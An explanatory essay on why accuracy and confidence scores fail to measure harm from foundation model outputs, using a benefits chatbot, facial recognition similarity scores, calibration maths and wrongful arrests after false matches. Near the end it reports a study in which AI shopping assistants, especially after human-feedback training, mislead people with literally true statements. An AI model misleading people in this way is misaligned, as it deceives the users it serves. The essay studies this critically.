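# Measuring the harm of foundation model outputs beyond accuracy and confidence scores

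## Accuracy, confidence and harm as three different quantities

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term and gave the language model GPT-3 as one example. Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants now run on such models.

A classifier picks a label from a fixed list. Given a claim for welfare benefits, it returns "eligible" or "not eligible", and anyone who knows the rules can mark the label right or wrong. A foundation model given the same claim writes a paragraph with a tone, an order, an emphasis and some omissions, and there are thousands of acceptable ways to write it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) concluded that it is harder with a foundation model than with a narrow system to predict how people will use it, how it can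 affect them, and therefore when it can cause harm.

Accuracy and confidence scores work well for classifiers, but they may not describe how an open-ended output affects people.

### One sentence, three readers

Suppose a city runs a benefits-advice chatbot on a foundation model. Rosa, Tom and Irene each have a letter dated 1 March, and each asks when the renewal form is due. The chatbot gives all three the same answer: "Return the form within 30 days of the date on your letter." The answer is correct, and the deadline is 31 March.

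Rosa looks at the top of her letter and posts the form on 20 March. Tom sent his form last week and was only checking. Irene's letter reached her on 9 March, and she takes "the date on your letter" to mean the day it arrived. She counts thirty days from then, gets 8 April, and posts the form on 2 April. The city stops her payments for two months while she reapplies, and she loses $800.

| Reader | Output correct? | Confidence score | What the reader did | Loss |
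|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Yes | 0.94 | Posted the form on time | $0 |
| Tom | Yes | 0.94 | Nothing further | $0 |
| Irene | Yes | 0.94 | Posted the form two days late | $800 |

### What the terms mean

Accuracy is the share of outputs that agree with a reference answer. Here the reference answers come from the city's rules, and the chatbot scores three out of three. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a broader definition from an international standard, which is closeness to the true values or to "the values accepted as being true". For language models, the accepted value is usually a stored answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models, and found that 81.3% scored at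 least some responses by exact match and 40.7% used no other method.

An accuracy figure also describes performance only on the questions tested. Executive Gov reported that a 2026 NIST publication distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (an estimate for the broader population of similar questions). A chatbot that correctly answers 95% of one list of deadline questions may do worse on the questions claimants type.

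A confidence score estimates how likely a single output is to be correct. Such scores are trustworthy if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the outputs with a confidence of 80% are correct. To check the chatbot's 0.94, an evaluator would collect many answers with scores near 0.94 and calculate the fraction that are correct. The match score that facial recognition systems report looks similar, but it measures how alike two faces are, not the chance that the match is correct.

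Harm is a setback to a person's or group's interests that an output causes or contributes to. The idea of a setback to interests comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who noted that an earthquake can do harm in the ordinary sense, but that harm in the usual legal sense requires a person to invade the interest, and this person can be the victim, acting negligently. Someone could therefore argue that Irene harmed herself by reading carelessly. On the broad definition, her $800 loss counts as harm either way because the sentence contributed to it, and who is to blame is a separate question. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) likewise places harm in people's lives and not in the output, as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation.

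*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) adds two useful terms from safety engineering. An attribute is an observable property of a system, such as the phrase "the date on your letter". A hazard is a condition in which an attribute goes outside safe bounds and creates the potential for harm, as when many claimants misread that phrase. Irene's lost payments are the harm. From here on, a harm measure is any procedure that assigns a number or grade to the harm an output or system does or could do. Many harm measures actually grade hazards.

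Severity is how bad a harm is for the person who suffers it, regardless of how likely it is. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) says that writers on AI rarely define harm precisely, and it lists reversibility and duration among the factors that affect severity. If the city backdates Irene's payments in May, she may only have had a few difficult months, but if she lost her flat in April, the backdated payments will not restore it.

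NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) combines the same two parts. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. If one reader in fifty misreads the sentence as Irene did, and each misreading costs $800, the expected loss is $16 per reader.

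In the standard that NIST follows, a system is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results when repeated, and valid to the degree that it captures what its makers say it does. Counting the commas in the chatbot's replies would be a reliable but invalid measure of harm. Putting "harm" or "safety" in a test's name does not make it valid. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran 13 open-source models on all 25 combinations of the prompt sets and scoring methods from five popular safety benchmarks. The choice of scoring method affected the results more than the choice of prompts did, and models in the middle of the ranking changed places. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) conclude that evaluators of generative AI face the measurement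 problems of the social sciences and should borrow methods from those fields.

### The argument that neither number measures harm

1. Accuracy and confidence scores concern correctness.
2. Much of what an open-ended output conveys has no single correct version.
3. The effect of an output depends on how a reader takes it and what the reader then does.
4. Mistakes differ greatly in severity.

Therefore neither accuracy nor confidence measures harm.

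Accuracy and confidence concern correctness by definition. In Irene's case, harm depends mostly on the reader. The three readers had the same sentence and the same score of 0.94, but they lost $0, $0 and $800. Harm therefore cannot be a function of accuracy and confidence alone, however complicated, because any such function would give all three readers the same loss.

"Return the form by 31 March" would have prevented the harm to Irene, and a stricter reference answer that required a calendar date would have marked the chatbot's version wrong. But someone would first have to look at claimants and find that they misunderstand the phrase. The redefined accuracy score would then include information about harm that somebody had gathered by other means.

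Some evidence suggests that testing with people changes the results of an evaluation. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish first-order effects, such as whether an output is accurate or toxic, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of use. They write that the biggest weakness of benchmarks is arguably that they cannot account for how people interpret and act on what they read. In a pilot by NIST (2025), evaluators gave applications risk scores out of ten, once with prompts fixed in advance and once with people using the application realistically. The score for an assistant for television viewers who wanted no spoilers rose from 2.29 with fixed prompts to 4.29 with people, while a meal planner's score fell from 6.30 to 2.80. These results only hint at how harm might change, because the scores measure validity and reliability and each pair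 describes one application. Still, raising both fixed-prompt scores, or lowering both, would not have made them match the scores with people.

Advice often has no single correct version. If Irene asks whether an appeal is worth the trouble, an encouraging reply and a discouraging one can both get every fact right and send her in opposite directions. Experts can still write a reference for open-ended advice, though it takes a lot of work. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a medical benchmark from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in those cases and had three physicians rate each one on how far its expected benefit outweighed its expected harm, which required 29 physicians and 12,747 ratings in total. For the appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three ratings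 fell within a three-point span of a nine-point scale 95.5% of the time. Because these ratings already weigh benefit against harm, a reference of this kind is most of a harm measure.

Accuracy does not reflect severity. It falls by the same amount whether the chatbot gives the wrong closing time for the benefits office or the wrong deadline for the form. In its chapter on trustworthiness, NIST asks evaluators to bear in mind that some failures can cause more harm than others, but few do, even in tests built for safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled justification for their levels.

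### The reply that accuracy is a good proxy

A defender of accuracy can grant every premise and still reply that the conclusion matters less than it seems, because accuracy can track harm without measuring it. Errors cause many harms, so a system that makes fewer errors should, on the whole, hurt fewer people, and accuracy is easy to compute. NIST holds that deploying inaccurate systems creates and increases risk. The reply is about averages, so Irene's case alone does not refute it. A similar argument applies to confidence scores. If they are well calibrated, the city can send the doubtful answers to a member of staff before anyone acts on them.

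A little algebra shows what the reply needs. Let *a* be accuracy, *r* the average harm from a right output and *w* the average harm from a wrong one. Then

average harm = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

If *r* is close to zero and *w* is the same for every system under comparison, average harm falls in a straight line as accuracy rises, so ranking systems by accuracy also ranks them by harm. But readers like Irene push *r* above zero, and differences in severity make *w* vary from one system to the next. *w* may also grow with accuracy, because people stop checking. Wu and colleagues warn that a model that is usually right can make physicians more likely to miss its errors. Suppose the city's chatbot is 90% accurate, claimants double-check it, and a wrong answer costs them $50 on average. With *r* at zero, the average harm is $5 per answer. If the city upgrades to 96% accuracy, but claimants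 stop checking and a wrong answer now costs them $150 on average, the average harm rises to $6.

Those figures are made up, and whether real systems behave like that is an empirical question. The most direct evidence comes from a setting where evaluators scored task success and harm on the same runs. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents, which are models that write and run software, on tasks that each have a designated harmful outcome. Every successful run either triggers that outcome or avoids it, so

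task accuracy = harmful success rate + safe success rate

and accuracy alone sets only a ceiling on the harmful share. At 95% accuracy, anything from none to 95% of the runs could be harmful successes. The leading agents averaged above 95% and still triggered the designated harms. This refutes the idea that high accuracy guarantees safe results. It is weaker evidence against the proxy in ordinary use, since the builders chose tasks in which success and harm could come together.

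Medicine offers a test closer to ordinary use. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, despite strong performance on tests of medical knowledge. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the advice lacked something the patient needed. They conclude that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient". The range weakens the argument that accuracy can serve as a proxy for harm, because a knowledge test that models have already saturated reveals little about which of them have low rates of potential harm and which have high ones. It does not refute that argument, because doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model did, so the models' medical competence plainly helped.

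Two other results seem relevant but do not test accuracy as a proxy for harm. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a panel of language models flagged as critical 13.4% of one model's answers to one set of medical questions and 2.9% of its answers to another. The paper concludes that benchmark accuracy is not a sufficient proxy for clinical safety, but its experiment did not measure the model's accuracy. The gap could reflect harder questions and more wrong answers, which would be consistent with accuracy being a good proxy. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on some safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. The paper suggests that such benchmarks may reward capability gains labelled as safety gains, with no reduction in overall risk, but the correlation could also mean that more capable models are safer.

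A study of many systems that traced scores to their effects on people would settle the dispute. Rismani and colleagues reviewed 257 computing papers, in a search that ended in February 2024, and collected 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles, mostly fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its output, to a harm that users later experienced.

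## What a facial recognition score reports and how people act on it

Facial recognition has more of the evidence needed to trace a score to its effects on people than most fields do. Systems compute a similarity score for every pair of faces they compare, and NIST has spent decades measuring how often such scores lead to errors. Psychologists have tested what people do when they see a system's decision, and lawsuits and news reports describe what happened to people whom police arrested after a false match.

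Facial recognition should be an easy case for a score because, unlike many of the questions people ask a chatbot, whether two photographs show the same person has a right answer. If a score fails to track harm here, a score attached to free text will probably do no better.

### From a photograph to a match

Suppose a detective has a still from a shop's security camera and wants to identify the person in it. The software finds the face in the image and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the face. According to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), developers train such a network by showing it pairs of photographs and adjusting its parameters to raise the similarity score when both photographs show the same person and lower it when they show different people.

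The similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors *x* and *y*,

similarity = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

where *x* · *y* means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*. Real face vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If *x* is (3, 4) and *y* is (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If *y* is (4, −3) instead, the similarity is 0. The score always lies between −1 and 1.

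Somebody then has to choose a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score is above it. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) used a research system from Imperial College London with a threshold of 0.3. The system's scores on the study's photographs ranged from −0.1 to 1.

Facial recognition systems can make one-to-one comparisons or one-to-many searches. A passport gate makes a one-to-one comparison between a traveller's face and the photograph in the passport, and gives a yes or a no. The detective needs a one-to-many search, which compares the still with every face in a gallery, such as a database of mugshots. The system can return every gallery face that scores above the threshold, or a ranked list of the most similar faces whatever their scores. The ranked list always has someone at the top,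 even if the person in the still is not in the gallery.

### How often the systems are wrong

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The system can also miss a true match by scoring two photographs of the same person below the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, so the false match rate is hard to interpret without the miss rate, and vice versa.

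In a one-to-many search, the error rates also depend on the gallery. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) lists the three settings that matter: the number of people in the gallery, the number of candidates the system returns, and the threshold. A police force needs to know all three to interpret a vendor's error rate.

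The best systems are now very accurate on good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists cites NIST figures for 30 March 2026 showing that the best system missed one true match in 500 when comparing pairs of mugshots at a threshold that let through one false match in a million. In NIST's one-to-many test, with a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, the best system of 2025 wrongly returned somebody in about one search in 300 and missed the right person in about one in 2,000. The error rate on that test had fallen to a fifth of its 2020 level.

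The detective, however, is searching with a still from security footage rather than a mugshot. The system that did best on mugshots in NIST's tests missed one true match in 30 when it searched a gallery of visa photographs for people photographed at a kiosk. Even that test is fairly easy, because people at a kiosk stand in front of the camera. Researchers cannot measure the rates that matter most to police nearly as precisely, because there are no large collections of images from security footage with known identities and demographic details.

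A single threshold also produces different false match rates for different groups of people. For the top system in March 2025, the rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Across the ten best systems, the rate averaged about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans. These ratios are less reliable for small groups, and wrongly labelled photographs may inflate them. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that in practice it finds a much smaller difference between racial groups, about 1.5 times, though in the same direction.

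Cuellar and colleagues used computer-generated faces and an open-source system to test how image quality affects facial recognition errors. They drew galleries of 167 faces, degraded the search images step by step by changing contrast, brightness, blur, pose or resolution, and ran the procedure 256 times. False matches were most common near the original image quality and mostly fell as the images got worse, although low contrast and high brightness could produce many of them. Misses rose as quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. Error rates were higher for women and for Black faces, and highest for Black women.

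The fixed threshold explains the result, because a badly blurred face does not resemble anyone closely enough to pass it. A ranked list lacks this protection, because when blur pushes the right person down the list, someone else takes first place. The gallery of 167 faces is also tiny by police standards, and the difference in size matters a great deal.

### Why the score is not the chance of a match

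A similarity score of 0.75 does not mean there is a 75% chance that the faces belong to the same person, although it looks that way. In their experiment, Mueller and colleagues thought that a threshold of 0.3 would confuse participants, so they stretched the scale to put the threshold at 0.5. A pair that had scored 0.65 now appeared as 0.75. The photographs and decisions stayed the same, so the chance of a match cannot have changed.

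The best-known dispute over how to read such a score concerns Amazon's Rekognition system. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through it at the default threshold of 80%, and it matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. A disproportionate share of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for finding celebrities on social media, and that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. It added that the racial mix of the ACLU's mugshots might explain the disparity. The ACLU answered that a system with an inaccurate default and little guidance was still dangerous.

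Amazon was right that the test used a low threshold. But a police officer who sees "80%" next to a face could easily think that four in five such matches are correct, which the score does not justify.

Researchers have tried to turn similarity scores into real confidence scores. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2022), in *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification*, start from the observation that a system is more likely to be wrong when the score is close to the threshold. For a declared match with score *s* and threshold *t*, their first measure is

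confidence = ½ + ½ × (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

With a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.3 gives a confidence of 50% and a score of 0.65 gives 75%. This is just another rescaling of the score, so Xu and colleagues add a calibration step. It uses pairs whose true answer is known to adjust the angles between vectors so that the confidence fits the results better. The adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, so every match decision stays the same.

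Neto, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *PIC-Score*, take a more direct route. They collect the scores of many pairs that show the same person and of many pairs that show different people, and estimate how common each score is in the two groups. Let *g*(*s*) be how common score *s* is among same-person pairs and *f*(*s*) how common it is among different-person pairs. Then

PIC score = *g*(*s*) / (*g*(*s*) + *f*(*s*))

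If a score of 0.4 is nine times as common among same-person pairs, its PIC score is 0.9.

The PIC score works well on test data. Neto and colleagues tried it on five face recognition models and four sets of photographs, and compared the stated confidence with the share of decisions that were correct. The average gap was between 0.06 and 2.9 percentage points, compared with 17 to 44 points for an uncalibrated measure that used only the distance from the threshold. In the PIC score's worst range of confidence values, the gap was between 4 and 55 points, partly because the easier sets had few pairs in some ranges.

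The simple formula assumes that same-person and different-person pairs are equally common. That may be a reasonable way to set up a test, but it's nothing like a police search. In a search of 10,000 mugshots, at most a handful of the comparisons involve the right person. Neto and colleagues say that users can put in other proportions to suit the application, and give the full formula for doing so. If *p* is the chance, before anyone looks at the score, that a pair shows the same person, then

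chance of a match = *p* × *g*(*s*) / (*p* × *g*(*s*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*(*s*))

If there is a 50% chance that the gallery of 10,000 faces contains the suspect, each face has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being the suspect before scoring. The formula then gives a face with a PIC score of 99.9% about a 5% chance of being the suspect, going by that score alone.

### The same threshold in a larger gallery

The size of the gallery affects how reliable a match is, even if the system, photograph and threshold stay the same. Suppose the false match rate is one in a million per comparison, the rate NIST used in the mugshot test above. As before, assume the gallery has a 50% chance of containing the suspect, and the system finds suspects 95% of the time when they are there.

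An average search then returns 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 correct candidates, however large the gallery is. The number of wrong candidates is the gallery size times one in a million. The share of returned candidates who are the right person is therefore

share right = 0.475 / (0.475 + gallery size × 0.000001)

| Gallery size | Right candidates per search | Wrong candidates per search | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
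| 10,000 | 0.475 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 0.475 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.475 | 1 | 32% |

A detective could see the same score after searching either gallery, but can be fairly sure of a returned candidate only if the search used the small one. A candidate returned from the large gallery is the wrong person about two times in three.

The share of matches that are correct also depends on the other assumptions. If there is only a 10% chance that the gallery contains the suspect, that share drops to 90% for the small gallery and 9% for the large one. If a poor photograph cuts the hit rate from 95% to 30%, the share in the large gallery falls to 13%, even though the photograph adds no false matches. If everyone in the small gallery belonged to a group with a false match rate 23 times higher, the share there would fall from 98% to 67%.

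Large searches can still work on good photographs if the operator raises the threshold as the gallery grows. Using NIST's 2025 results for 1.6 million mugshots, and again assuming a 50% chance that the suspect is in the gallery, more than 99% of the searches that returned somebody would have returned the right person. With a still from a security camera, a search at such a strict threshold may return nobody, which gives a detective a reason to lower it.

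The example also shows why forensic methods shouldn't be compared by false positive rate alone, as they often are, without counting how many comparisons each method makes. Cuellar and colleagues list example false positive rates of 0.0001% for facial recognition, 0.1% for fingerprint comparison and 1.01% for firearm comparison, and conclude that facial recognition, properly validated and regulated, should count as a valuable investigative tool. They may be right, but if the facial recognition rate is per comparison, a search of a million faces would produce about one false match on average, while an examiner who compares a bullet with one suspect's gun would have about a 1% chance of making one.

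### What people do when they see a score or a verdict

Police forces often require a person to look at the candidates before anyone acts on them. That helps only if the person can catch the system's mistakes, and strangers' faces are hard to match. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, cite average error rates of around 30% for professional examiners on simulated searches.

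Their own experiment tested whether a score sways the person checking the match. They showed 149 US adults a photograph of a robber and three candidates that a search had supposedly found. Each candidate had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, and the experimenters shuffled which face got which score. Participants rated faces with higher scores as more similar to the robber. On a seven-point scale, faces labeled 98 averaged 4.21, those labeled 90 averaged 3.58, and those labeled 84 averaged 3.20.

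The scores did not change whom people picked. Of the 110 participants who identified one of the three faces as the robber, 34.5% chose the face scored 98, 31.8% the face scored 90 and 33.6% the face scored 84. Stewart and Kukucka describe both tasks in their experiment as showing that bias impeded identification, but their data on the scores support only an effect on perceived similarity. The scores may have been too close together to affect the choice, since even the lowest was 84. Many participants also seem to have paid little attention, as only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on six simple statements about what they had seen.

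A second task in the same experiment, which gave each candidate a randomly assigned biographical detail, did affect participants' choices. Among participants who picked someone, 51.2% picked the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26.2% the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time, and 22.6% the man who had served in the Coast Guard. All the faces in this task were Black and all the faces in the score task were White, so the experiment can't settle whether biographies sway people more than scores do. I'm less worried about the scores' influence than about how many participants accused someone, which neither task was designed to test. Every candidate was presumably innocent, yet 74% of participants in the score task accused one of them.

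A plain verdict has a clearer effect on decisions. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers twelve difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw no label, and the rest saw either "same person" or "different people" above each pair, supposedly from a computer or another human. The labels were unrelated to whether the faces matched. When a pair of different people was labelled "same person", volunteers wrongly called it a match 25% of the time, against 17% with the label "different people" and 19% with no label. The label's supposed source made no difference.

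Howard and colleagues examined whether the labels made people worse at telling faces apart, by distracting them from the faces, or changed how much similarity people required before calling a match. People's ability to tell faces apart stayed about the same, but their standard for a match shifted by as much as a full step on a seven-point scale, enough to change an answer from "I am not sure" to "somewhat certain".

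Mueller and colleagues tested whether people do better with the score than with the verdict. They used 160 pairs of faces, of which only 10% showed two different people, because impostors are rare at a real border. Participants judged each pair first without help and then with it. One group of 54 saw the similarity score and knew the threshold, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

Seeing only the system's verdict improved people's accuracy about as much as seeing its score. But people who saw only the verdict were more inclined to call a match, and their confidence rose by the same amount whether the score was far from the threshold or right next to it. People who saw the score adjusted their confidence to it. Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing the score.

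Their system made no mistakes on these photographs, so the experiment could not show whether a score helps people to reject a false match, which is what a wrongly matched person needs them to do. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used a system that did make mistakes. Their 75 participants saw the verdict alone for half of the pairs and the verdict with a similarity percentage for the other half. Adding the percentage raised performance by 1.13% and made people more certain of their answers, but it did not help them to reject the system's wrong verdicts. The percentage could have helped, because most of the wrong verdicts had scores close to the threshold.

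The two results are compatible. Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score alone makes people weigh the evidence, while a score next to a verdict makes the verdict more convincing. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because neither experiment compared all three displays on a system that makes errors.

People do not always follow the system, even when it is right. Participants in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues could have scored 100% by copying its answers, but none did. Carragher and Hancock (2023), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, found that people helped by the system did worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often let its errors stand, even on pairs that more than 89% of people normally get right. People rely on the system more when they are rushed, according to *Time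 Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*.

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and a trained examiner with weeks to work may do much better. But many people who run real searches have no such training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that found untrained users across seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

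### Wrongful arrests after a false match

By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a facial recognition error. Most of the people arrested were Black. By June, CBS News put the number at over a dozen in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). The man in that report is suing several law enforcement agencies, according to ABC News in *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful* (2026).

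These are only the cases that came to light, so they give a minimum number of mistakes but not an error rate. New York's police department alone made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition in its first five years of using it, and we can't tell from the known mistakes how many of those arrests were sound.

In one of the worst cases, police investigating a brutal assault on a security guard ran a facial recognition search on a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face. The system returned Christopher Gatlin as a possible match. Police then steered the guard towards identifying him, which they later admitted was improper, and arrested Gatlin without corroborating evidence. He spent 17 months in jail and took two years to clear his name.

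In other cases, too, there was evidence that should have stopped the arrest or ended it quickly:

| Person | What pointed away from the match | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Porcha Woodruff | She was eight months pregnant, and the carjacker in the footage was not | 11 hours in detention |
| Robert Williams | He had an alibi, which police did not investigate | Arrest, with his daughters watching |
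| Trevis Williams | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the victim's first description | Arrest |
| Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee | She had never been to North Dakota, where the fraud took place | Nearly six months in jail, and the loss of her home |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | He was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque | Arrest and jail, until prosecutors dropped the charges |

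The first four accounts come from the Federation of American Scientists. *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million* (TechSpot, 2026) adds that US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective. Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as probable cause with nothing to back it up, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026).

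In each case, the system returned the wrong person. Better technology would have prevented some of these arrests, and the higher false match rates for Black faces are probably one reason so many of the victims are Black. But searches of a large gallery ordinarily return some wrong candidates, as the arithmetic above shows, and police who know this can plan for it. If a detective checks a candidate's alibi and rules them out, the wrong match does them very little harm.

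The remaining failures lay in how people used the result, and some began before the search. In one case, the security image was too poor to produce any result. A detective who thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead, so even a high score measured only resemblance to Harrelson.

Other errors came afterwards, when police used photo line-ups to confirm a match. The search has already picked out someone who resembles the culprit, so a witness who chooses that person may only be noticing the same resemblance rather than providing independent evidence. The person who picked Robert Williams from a line-up had not witnessed the theft, but worked for the store's insurance company and had watched the same poor video as the police. Detroit now requires other evidence before police can put a facial recognition suspect in a line-up.

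Requiring police to treat a match only as a lead may not be enough to prevent wrongful arrests. New York's police have this rule, under which a match does not establish probable cause, but they still arrested Trevis Williams after the victim picked him from a line-up. In his complaint, Osorio says that the police department in Florence, Kentucky, had a similar policy, and he accuses a detective of relying on the match alone. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

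A similarity score could not have distinguished Woodruff's case, in which she was held for 11 hours, from Gatlin's, in which he was held for 17 months. The score measures how alike two face vectors are, and those vectors contain no information about alibis, line-ups or how long a court will hold someone. Even a perfectly calibrated probability of a match would not include that information.

Measuring the harm of a facial recognition match requires a record of what happens after it. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in its stores to spot supposed shoplifters. Because of false alerts, employees followed, confronted and searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. It found that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy or taught staff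 that alerts could be wrong, and had no procedure for tracking false alerts or what employees did in response to them.

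## Why a correct output can harm and a wrong one may not

A false facial recognition match does little harm if a detective checks it and rules the person out. Text can also be wrong but harmless, or correct but harmful. Each cell of this table gives an output and its reader.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "The benefits office closes at five," to someone planning a visit | "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns," to a saver who does not know how risky the fund is and loses money |
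| Wrong | "Thomas Edison invented the telephone," to someone who is idly curious | "You can claim the discount after you fly," to a passenger whose airline allows no such thing |

The sentence about the fund comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) uses both wrong answers as examples, and the one about the discount resembles what Air Canada's chatbot told a customer.

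The same output can harm one reader and not another. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use language models regularly, a model recommended ethanol to one participant for sterilizing lab frogs, which would have killed the frogs. The participant noticed the problem, but a new student might not have. Participants treated made-up facts and misread questions as routine nuisances, and they put outputs that could damage their work, safety or professional standing in a separate category.

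Many wrong answers do no harm beyond the time it takes to correct them. Correct outputs that cause harm are a bigger problem for anyone who uses accuracy as a proxy for harm, because improving accuracy cannot remove that harm.

### Harm without a false statement

Liang and colleagues use the word "paltering" for misleading people with statements that are literally true, as the sentence about the fund does. They measured what it costs in a simulated shop, where an AI assistant helped people choose among three products. The shoppers could see only the prices, and the assistant had information about the features. A second model marked each reply for four kinds of misleading language, and a regression estimated how much each kind lowered the value that shoppers got from their choice:

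value = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × empty rhetoric + *b*₂ × weasel words + *b*₃ × paltering + *b*₄ × unverified claims

Each kind of language counts as 1 if the reply contains it and 0 if not, so *b*₃ is the change in value associated with paltering when the other three stay the same. At first, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in value to shoppers and unverified claims with a drop of 0.58, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers then used a version of the assistant trained on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly. The drop associated with paltering grew to 0.89, while the drop for unverified claims stayed about the same, at 0.53.

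These figures are rough. The assistants ran on small models that are now old, and human raters agreed very little on what counts as misleading language. Assistants may also have misled shoppers with true statements most often when the cheapest product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, in which case a bad purchase was likely anyway. Still, the experiment is fairly direct evidence that true statements can harm people about as much as unsupported ones.

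With private information, the harm usually depends on the output being correct. If a violent man asks a chatbot for his former partner's new address, a wrong answer protects her, though it may endanger whoever lives at the address it gives. In such cases, *r* is larger than *w* in the earlier formula for average harm, so average harm rises with accuracy.

Some accuracy tests measure an ability that threatens privacy. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) studied an OpenAI model that scores how well text fits an image. Without task-specific training, CLIP picked the right name for 59.2% of celebrity photographs from a list of 100 names, and for 43.3% from a list of 1,000. A higher score would mean that CLIP was better at both sorting photographs and identifying strangers.

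An output can demean a group without making a claim. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, start from the idea that people do things with sentences. "Can you pass the salt?" has a wording, a purpose (to make a request) and effects (somebody passes the salt). They define an output as demeaning if it disempowers a group by setting it apart from others. Assertions can do this, but so can orders, promises and expressions of feeling, which are neither true nor false. A fact-checker could not check "Keep those people out of our street", for example, because it is an order.

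A true statement can still demean someone through its choice of words. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "the female walked into the room", which reduces a person to an adjective. Such a caption may describe the picture accurately, though readers will disagree about how offensive it is.

Other harms appear only when someone compares many outputs. Wang and colleagues ran a captioning system on 17,360 photographs and checked which visible objects it mentioned, controlling for each object's size and position. The system mentioned ties less often when annotators had labelled the main person female, and dresses less often when they had labelled the person male. "A woman at a desk" is a correct caption for a woman in a tie, but thousands of such captions could reinforce the idea that ties are for men. Some of the differences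 may be harmless, since a few of the unmentioned dresses belonged to people in the background.

### Grading without a reference answer

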